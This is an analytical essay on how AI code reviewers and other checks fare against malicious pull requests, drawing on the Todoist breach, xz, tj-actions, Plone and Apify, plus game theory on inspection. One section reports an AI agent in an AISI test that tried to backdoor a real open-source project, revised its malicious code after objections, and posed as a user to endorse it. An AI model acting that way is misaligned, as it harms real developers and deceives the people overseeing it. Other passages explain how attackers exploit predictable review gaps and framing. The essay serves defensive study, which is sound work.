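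The workflow files gave the attacker a route to other systems, because credentials collected from the automated jobs led to control of an employee's account. Whoever reviewed the changes, the breach would have been much smaller if those jobs had not had access to such powerful credentials. Lazzaroni reports that Doist has since tightened the permissions of its automated jobs. According to Faisal (2026), in *Todoist Confirms Data Breach*, the company also revoked the exposed credentials and restricted remote command execution.

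### What the chief executive said about the reviewer

Amir Salihefendić, Doist's chief executive, described the AI reviewer's part in posts on X the following weekend. *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 28 he said the reviewer had handled the attacker's pull requests "like completely normal PRs". He said a junior developer would have raised the alarm. He also said the reviewer ran on "some of the best models right now", and he believed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was one of them.

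Salihefendić blamed a missing instruction, saying the team "didn't have enough guardrails" telling the reviewer to look for exfiltration, which means sending data out of a company's systems without permission. The team added a check for exfiltration on November 24 at 20:27 UTC, just over 27 hours after the monitoring software flagged the attacker's account.

On November 29, Salihefendić added that the reviewer was not the root flaw. The attacker had first compromised a developer, so the pull requests came from a trusted account. The company's leading theory, which is unconfirmed, is that the attacker got into an employee's device.

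The two statements are compatible. Without the stolen credential, there would have been no harmful pull requests to review. But review is one of the few safeguards that can still work after someone steals an account, because it provides a second opinion on changes that appear to come from the account's owner. The trusted name explains why the changes looked ordinary, but it is a poor reason to expect less of the reviewer.

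It is less clear that a correct review would have prevented the theft. If the altered workflow files ran before anyone read the changes, as automated jobs often do, a warning would have come too late to protect the first credentials. It could still have greatly limited the damage, since about 16 hours passed between the first use of the stolen credential and the theft of the administrative one.

Salihefendić's remark about a junior developer is also hard to assess without knowing whether a person read the pull requests. The attack began on a Sunday, when fewer people were probably working. The remark overestimates human reviewers if somebody read and approved the pull requests, and if nobody read them, it compares the AI reviewer with a hypothetical human reviewer. There is no good baseline in either case without counts of how often reviewers comment on workflow files.

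Doist's reviewer, a capable model, checked these pull requests and found nothing wrong, so path filters don't explain the mistake. Salihefendić's explanation fits the experiment by Braz and colleagues, in which asking people to look for security problems made them much more likely to find one. People and models may both need to be told what to look for.

Salihefendić said the improved reviewer detects exfiltration attempts, and that models won't do this "out of the box". The detection is encouraging but unsurprising, because the team wrote the check after seeing the attack. The claim about models is a broad conclusion from one company's reviewer. Doist could test both claims by running the old and new versions on the attacker's changes, on different attacks and on ordinary changes to workflow files, several times each because verdicts can vary between runs.

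### The same reviewer three weeks earlier

On November 3, Doist had published its own account of the reviewer, which it calls Doistbot, in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2* (Prasad, 2026). According to that account, the number of pull requests was growing by a double-digit percentage every month in the summer of 2025, and engineers had to wait for reviews. Doist built Doistbot to "complement human code reviews". A year later, it was doing about 4,500 reviews a month for less than $2 each on average, roughly a tenth of what comparable products cost.

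The first version received the diff and instructions about the team's conventions, architecture and best practices. Prasad shows two of its comments, one about a function that appeared in two places and the other about a placeholder left where the program should have shown a real name. Both comments are useful and concern honest mistakes in the application's code. The description of a later version also lists "built-in security checks", though these may have been meant to protect the reviewer itself from misuse.

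Prasad judges Doistbot mainly by its cost, its use and the quality of its feedback. A reviewer can do well on all three and still miss an attack, because ordinary work almost never includes one. Doist's developers could see every week whether Doistbot flagged duplicated code, but they had no similar chance to see whether it flagged credential theft. The company would have had to plant harmful-looking changes to test that.

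Prasad also describes a period when Doistbot lacked context. It first ran as an automated job inside each project, where it could open other files. The team then moved it to a separate service, which was easier to install but at first could read only the diff. Prasad calls this a major regression because the reviewer could no longer follow code from one part of a project to another. The team later rebuilt it on Pi, a coding agent. If Salihefendić is right that a junior developer would have spotted the problem, missing context is unlikely to explain why Doistbot didn't.

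To control costs, the team adopted open models, which anyone can download and run, and "dynamic routing", which generally means choosing a model for each task. This makes Salihefendić's uncertainty about the models more important, because Doistbot may have used GPT-6.2 Astra for some reviews and a cheaper model for the attacker's pull requests. The company's logs should record which model reviewed those pull requests. Without that information, we can't learn much about any particular model from this case.

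The new check will also raise false alarms, because many legitimate workflow files send data elsewhere, for example to publish a release. If it wrongly flagged 1% of Doistbot's 4,500 monthly reviews, developers would see 45 false alarms a month, and most months would have no real attack. Limiting the check to changes that affect credentials or automated jobs would reduce that number, and it would be reasonable to have a person review those few changes anyway.

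### A harmful pull request that someone caught

In the clearest recent example of a reader stopping an attack, the attacker was an AI agent. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, which covered several models, an agent took unauthorized action on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

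The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, that was supposed to break into a simulated company network. The agent searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and wrongly decided that a real project was part of it. It planned to add harmful code to that project and wait for an automatic update to carry the code into the simulated network.

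The agent opened a pull request containing a working bug fix as well as the harmful code. If the maintainer had merged it, the code could have reached the project's developers and, through the project's release workflow, people who downloaded the program. Over 34 hours, the agent produced three versions of the harmful part, replacing each one after someone objected. It also posed as a user of the software on a second account and said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong.

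Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old with no formal role in the review, objected to the pull request. SC Media, which identifies the project as myNetwork, reports that Demir warned its maintainer about malware in the code. The maintainer closed the pull request.

This attempt had some disadvantages that the Todoist attack did not. It came from an unfamiliar account, which may have made readers more suspicious. The project was public, so someone outside it could read the change. The bug fix may not have helped either, since Paul and colleagues found in Chromium OS records that reviewers had much higher odds of catching a security defect in a change meant to fix a bug.

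The replacements also show why it isn't enough to review only the first version, as Copilot's automatic reviews do by default. The second account's endorsement shows that a comment saying the code was checked is not evidence that anyone checked it. Demir's warning was more useful because it named a problem that the maintainer could check.

The episode is better evidence about how a suspicious change was reviewed than about how AI agents usually behave. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the model providers' cybersecurity safeguards were off. AISI said these conditions differ from commercial use, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident, but that the behavior was more severe than it had expected. AISI was uncertain how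 far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage Willison quotes.

Anthropic has said little about this case. In a post about four other incidents during cybersecurity tests, it said it also planned to assess the AISI transcripts. In those four, Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it anyway. That explanation doesn't apply to AISI's test, where the internet access was intentional.

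### Harmful code outside the diff

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In early 2024, two of its releases contained a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on affected machines through their remote login service. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Other accounts had pressed the original maintainer to accept more help.

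Part of the harmful code was in files presented as test data. A build file that was in the release packages but missing from the project's public repository brought the harmful code into the finished program. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins on a test system were slower than expected.

Test and build files get fewer comments than production code when they change together, which may have helped the xz attack. But Jia Tan could accept changes without anyone else's approval, and the malicious build file was in the release but not in the repository, so even a careful reader of the repository could not have seen it. A tool that compared each release with the repository could have found the difference. A person would still have had to follow up its warnings, because published packages often contain extra files for legitimate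 reasons.

The tj-actions compromise of March 2025 also gave many reviewers no change to review. An action is a ready-made step for workflow files, and more than 23,000 repositories used tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files a change affects. An attacker with a stolen credential redirected the action's existing version labels to harmful code, which exposed credentials in the logs of automated jobs. A project that referred to one of those labels ran the new code the next time its job started, even though its own workflow file had not changed. The security company StepSecurity detected the attack from unexpected network traffic.

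In this case, projects were largely protected if their workflow file specified an exact version of the code instead of a label that could be moved. That choice mattered more than anyone's attention on the day. An AI reviewer could help by asking for an exact version whenever a developer adds an outside action, long before anyone attacks it.

OpenAI had a similar problem in March 2026, when an automated job used in signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used outside package. The job had access to the certificate that identifies software as OpenAI's, though the company concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained it. The harmful code was in the package, so reading OpenAI's own files would not have revealed it. A reviewer could have asked earlier why a job with access to that certificate needed to download outside packages, but AI reviewers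 seldom ask such questions.

### Changes that never reached a reviewer

Someone with enough access can sometimes put code in a repository without opening a pull request, for example with a force push, which replaces the recorded history of a branch (a separate line of work in the repository). Projects can forbid force pushes to their main branch, and two incidents in 2026 show how much that setting matters.

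The first was at Plone, an open-source system for managing websites. On January 7, someone used a former contributor's account to force-push malicious code, as van Rees explained in *Security incident on plone GitHub org with force pushes* (2026). The contributor still had permission to change the code. According to GitHub, the attackers had created an access token for the account and waited two months before using it.

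GitHub recorded malicious pushes to five Plone repositories. The attack succeeded in one that, unlike most of Plone's repositories, did not block force pushes to its main branch. The harmful code was in a settings file for a development tool, in what otherwise looked like a routine version update after a release. It mostly targeted developers who built the software, rather than people who used the finished product.

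Plone's maintainers noticed the attack because GitHub had automatically added notes about force pushes to some open pull requests, and they later found the change on the main branch. Their attention mattered, but an unexpected event prompted it rather than a diff waiting for approval. If the version update had gone through review, a reviewer told to treat release updates as mechanical might well have passed over it.

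The second incident was at Apify, a company that provides tools for collecting data from websites. Apify's *Security Incident Notification* (2026) describes how an attacker used an employee's GitHub account on March 6 to force-push malicious code to several branches. The company's rules kept the code out of every main or protected branch. Apify suspended the account and finished reversing the changes about two hours and 40 minutes after detecting the attack.

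Neither outcome depended on how well a reviewer read the code. Blocking force pushes costs almost nothing, works equally well for every kind of file and isn't affected by fatigue, so a project should do it before paying for a better AI reviewer. Plone has since blocked them on the main and maintenance branches of all its repositories.

An attack can also reach production code. In November 2026, 1Password (2026) announced that someone had taken over an employee's GitHub account and pushed malicious code to the password manager's backend services, which then downloaded customers' names and email addresses. The attacker did not get the contents of customers' password vaults. The announcement doesn't mention code review, so review may have failed or never happened.

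### Comparing the cases

| Case | Where the harmful code was | Review before the code took effect | How someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz, 2024 | Test data and a build file | No independent approval needed | An engineer investigated slow logins |
| tj-actions, 2025 | An outside action used by workflow files | None in the projects that used it | A security company saw unusual network traffic |
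| Plone, January 2026 | Tool settings and other files used in building | None | Maintainers saw automatic notes about force pushes |
| Apify, March 2026 | Not disclosed | None | Not disclosed |
| Mythos 5, July 2026 | Not disclosed | Yes | A bystander read the diff |
| 1Password, November 2026 | Backend services | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Todoist, November 2026 | Workflow files | An AI reviewer saw it, but perhaps too late | Monitoring software flagged a new account |

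Only one of these seven attacks is known to have failed because someone read the change. These incidents can't show how often review stops an attack, because a reviewer who rejects a suspicious pull request usually just closes it without publishing an incident report. There could be hundreds of unreported rejections for every breach, or very few. We know about the attempt on myNetwork mainly because a government institute was running the agent and disclosed what the agent did.

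Published cases are also poor evidence about which files reviewers neglect. Suppose attackers submit 90 harmful changes to workflow files and 10 to production code, and reviewers catch 90% of each. Nine workflow changes and one production change get through. Counting the resulting breaches would make reviewers look much worse at checking workflow files, although they caught the same share of both.

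Attackers may prefer workflow files even when reviewers read them closely, because the files can provide credentials, which the Todoist attacker needed. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports a much larger campaign, in which an attacker used thousands of stolen accounts to plant credential-stealing code in automated jobs. The code ran in at least 1,806 repositories. An attacker operating at that scale is unlikely to have studied each project's review habits, so the value of the credentials seems to explain the choice of target better than a lack of attention from reviewers does.

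AISI's figures are unusual because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs under particular test conditions, but that rate doesn't measure how often reviewers catch a harmful change. The figures are also weak evidence for comparing models. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, but a single agent took most of the 19, and as The Hacker News points out, AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

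Companies could collect better figures themselves. A security team could submit harmless imitations of an attack from ordinary employee accounts, spread them across production code, tests, build specifications and workflow files, and record which ones people and AI reviewers stopped and which they missed. The team would have to run the imitations where they could not reach real credentials, and remove them afterwards. Doist could have used such a drill to find the missing instruction before an attacker did.

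## What theory says about attackers who respond to scrutiny

An attacker can study how a project reviews changes and act accordingly. A standard game-theory model of this situation is the inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) defines it as a game in which an inspector with limited resources tries to verify that someone is following rules they have a reason to break. Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. In a closely related model, the security game, a defender has too few guards to cover every target.

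### Two places and one check

Suppose an attacker could put a harmful change in either of two places. A successful attack does 10 units of damage to the project at the first and 4 at the second. The project can check only one place, a check always catches the attack, and the attacker knows how the project decides where to check.

If the project always checks the first place, the attacker goes to the second and the project loses 4. Suppose instead that the project checks the first place with probability p and the second otherwise. An attack on the first place succeeds when the project is checking the second, so the expected loss is 10 × (1 − p). An attack on the second place has an expected loss of 4 × p. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the project does best when the two are equal. That happens when p is 5/7, and the expected loss is then about 2.9 wherever the attack goes.

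| How the project checks | Loss if the first place is attacked | Loss if the second place is attacked | Loss when the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always the second | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each half the time | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| First 5/7, second 2/7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A predictable gap therefore does more harm than a well-chosen random one. But tossing a coin to decide which place to check is worse than always checking the first, because it leaves the more valuable place open too often. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) likewise warns that attackers can exploit a defender who simply chooses at random.

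The project can reveal how likely it is to check each place, as long as it hides where it will check next. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) proved that in a broad class of security games, the best probabilities to use against an attacker who can observe them are also a sound choice against one who can't. Los Angeles International Airport has used this kind of model to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used it to assign marshals to flights. The result can fail when an attacker can strike several targets at once, as someone who submits several changes might.

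The example also assumes a perfect check. Suppose a check catches only a third of attacks, about the share of known problems that the best AI reviewers found in most tests. If the project always checks the first place, the expected loss there is still 6.7, compared with 4 at the unchecked second place. The attacker has no reason to move, and shifting any checks to the second place would increase the loss. With these numbers, random checking reduces the loss only if a check catches more than 60% of attacks. A project with a weak reviewer should therefore improve its checks where the potential loss is largest before trying to make them less predictable.

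The attacker in this example also loses nothing by getting caught. When there is a penalty, an inspector can gain by openly committing to a random schedule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. In von Stengel's model, the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Such a commitment should work better on employees and established contributors than on someone using a stolen account, who has little to lose. The model also shows why a budget that visibly runs out, such as a monthly cap on AI reviews, is dangerous.

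### When people can predict the checks

Field studies show that people respond to a known schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied air quality in the United States, where many monitoring sites measured particles only one day in six, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. Satellite data from 2001 to 2013 showed 1.6% less particle pollution around these sites on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% in counties where recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, which gave them a stronger incentive to reduce pollution on those days. Sites that measured every day had no gap, but they cost about twice as much to run.

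*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested ways of enforcing Chile's September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. The researchers randomly varied how often inspectors visited markets and how predictable the visits were, and sent trained shoppers to find out who was still selling hake. Predictable inspections became less effective as vendors learned which days to avoid selling it.

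Frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think that vendors learned more about how the inspectors worked with each visit. Some vendors hid the fish, while others claimed they had frozen it before the ban. Enforcement reduced open sales of fresh hake by about 18 percentage points. When the researchers included hidden and frozen fish, the drop was 13 points, which could be due to chance.

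More AI review may not always be better, because authors can learn something from every comment about what the reviewer notices. The comparison with the Chilean vendors is limited, though, because they could still sell on days without an inspection, whereas a project that reviews every change has no unreviewed periods.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in Rajasthan, India, in which some police stations held drunk-driving checkpoints at the best location every time and others rotated them among three locations. Where the checkpoints rotated, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. Where they stayed in one place, the researchers found no significant change.

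Rotation isn't always best, because drivers have to learn a pattern before they can avoid the checkpoints. In a 2024 version of the paper, Banerjee and colleagues used a model of drivers' learning to estimate the best strategy if drivers had correctly understood the campaign from the start, which was a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road. As in the example with two places, most but not all of the checks go where they matter most.

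### How much of the activity moves

The worked example assumes that an attacker can move freely from one place to another. Criminologists call such a move displacement. They have looked for it in more than 100 crime-prevention projects and found that it usually does not happen. When it does, usually only part of the crime moves. Crime sometimes falls in neighbouring areas too. Offenders tend to prefer places and methods they know, and some give up when their usual opportunity disappears.

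Displacement can also be partial online. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a police operation against services that knock websites offline for a fee. More than half of the sites seized in the first round came back, after a median of one day, but the new addresses had 80% to 90% less traffic. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first round and hardly at all after the second. The overall effect lasted about six weeks at most.

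Closing a gap in review might therefore stop some attacks rather than move them elsewhere, but crime research may make this look more likely than it is. A burglar who changes neighbourhoods has to learn new streets, while someone with access to a project can usually edit many of its files from the same account. However, files are not interchangeable, since an attacker who needs credentials gains little from a file that can't access them.

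Some attackers don't adapt to reviewers, as the campaign with thousands of hijacked GitHub accounts suggests. Past incidents are a good guide to where these attackers will strike, and a defence designed for a perfectly informed opponent would waste some effort against them.

Scrutiny can also change who carries out a crime. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, reports that after the port of Rotterdam introduced new security measures, port employees began helping cocaine traffickers by bypassing checks or supplying access cards. CREST found this kind of shift in only one study, so it may be uncommon. In software, attackers have used a trusted account, as at Todoist, or avoided review altogether, as at Plone and Apify. Closer review would give attackers more reason to do either, so projects also need to protect accounts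 and limit their permissions.

### Predictable gaps in AI review

Like the published pollution calendar, an AI reviewer's default exclusions are public, and they apply to every project that keeps the defaults. Tired human reviewers also skip files, but not always the same ones. An AI reviewer could therefore catch more honest mistakes than people do and still leave a gap that is easier for attackers to predict.

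It is safer to assume that attackers know which files are excluded, and to check each one some other way, than to hide the list. Projects need the list to know which files a person or another tool must check, and an attacker might work it out anyway.

The inspected party may also control some of the inspector's information. Avenhaus and colleagues discuss games in which that party can manipulate the data being inspected, and in code review the author usually describes the change. Published tests, including *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), found that the way a change is presented can sway AI reviewers and that removing the presentation restored detection. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one test that found no significant effect.

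### Shared blind spots

When many projects use the same AI reviewer, they may all miss the same problem. Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user yet produce worse overall results than less precise but independent judgments, because everyone makes the same errors. An attacker who learns what a shared AI reviewer misses could use that knowledge against thousands of projects, whereas learning what one project's human reviewers miss reveals little about the next project.

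Using different models helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were also strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.82).

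These figures don't prove that the models share a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that estimates of monoculture depend on the baseline, since two unrelated models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. An attack that every reviewer misses gets through either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model with different training might make up for a shared flaw, while a hard problem may need more time or a human expert.

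The evidence from code review is more encouraging. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples and concluded that they largely detect the same bugs. No model found anything in 19 samples and all five found something in 55, but in the other 76, about half, some models found something and others found nothing. Zhang and colleagues also report that many of the valid comments in their test came from only one model. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test on 1,000 pull requests in which combining several reviews raised a joint score for accuracy and coverage by up to 44%.

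A project can lose much of this benefit by requiring its reviewers to agree. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research on writing and repairing code in which selecting for diversity achieved up to 95% of the gain that fully independent models would provide. Copilot's Lite level, which requires agreement, probably gives up some of that gain in return for fewer false alarms.

Reviewers should also reach their verdicts separately. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models shifted their scores when they could see an earlier score, although the effect was weakest in code review.

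### Full coverage, varied reviewers and random deep checks

Whether reviewing every change with AI reduces the damage from an attack depends on how good the review is. In the example with two places, suppose again that a check catches a third of attacks, but the project can now run two checks. The table shows the expected loss when the attacker chooses the better target.

| How the project uses two checks | Expected loss |
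|---|---|
| One on each place | 6.7 |
| Both on the first place, with independent reviewers | 4.4 |
| Both on the first place, with identical blind spots | 6.7 |

Covering both places doesn't help here because the attacker already preferred the first. Adding a second reviewer to the first place helps a lot if it catches a third of what the first reviewer misses (10 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 4.4), and not at all if it misses the same attacks. Full coverage is worth more when the checks are better or the places matter about equally. It also catches honest mistakes, which happen regardless of where reviewers look. It is sensible to have one AI reviewer read everything and to add a different model or a person for the changes that could do the most damage.

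Random deep checks make it harder for an attacker to rely on a known weakness in the routine review. Suppose a project randomly picks one change in ten for a careful reading by a person. An attacker who needs one change has a 10% chance of facing that reader, while one who needs five has a 41% chance of facing the reader at least once (1 − 0.9^5). The project can raise these odds for sensitive files by picking changes to them more often. It should pick changes after the author's last edit and finish the reading before any of the code runs.

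Random checks also help a project learn what its routine review misses. If people closely check only suspicious-looking changes, they learn little about ordinary-looking ones. A random sample includes both, so the project can estimate how many problems get through in each kind of file, after adjusting for any files it picked more often. Real attacks are probably too rare to appear in the sample, so it would mostly measure honest mistakes. To measure how well reviewers catch deliberate harm, the project would still need to plant harmless imitations of attacks.
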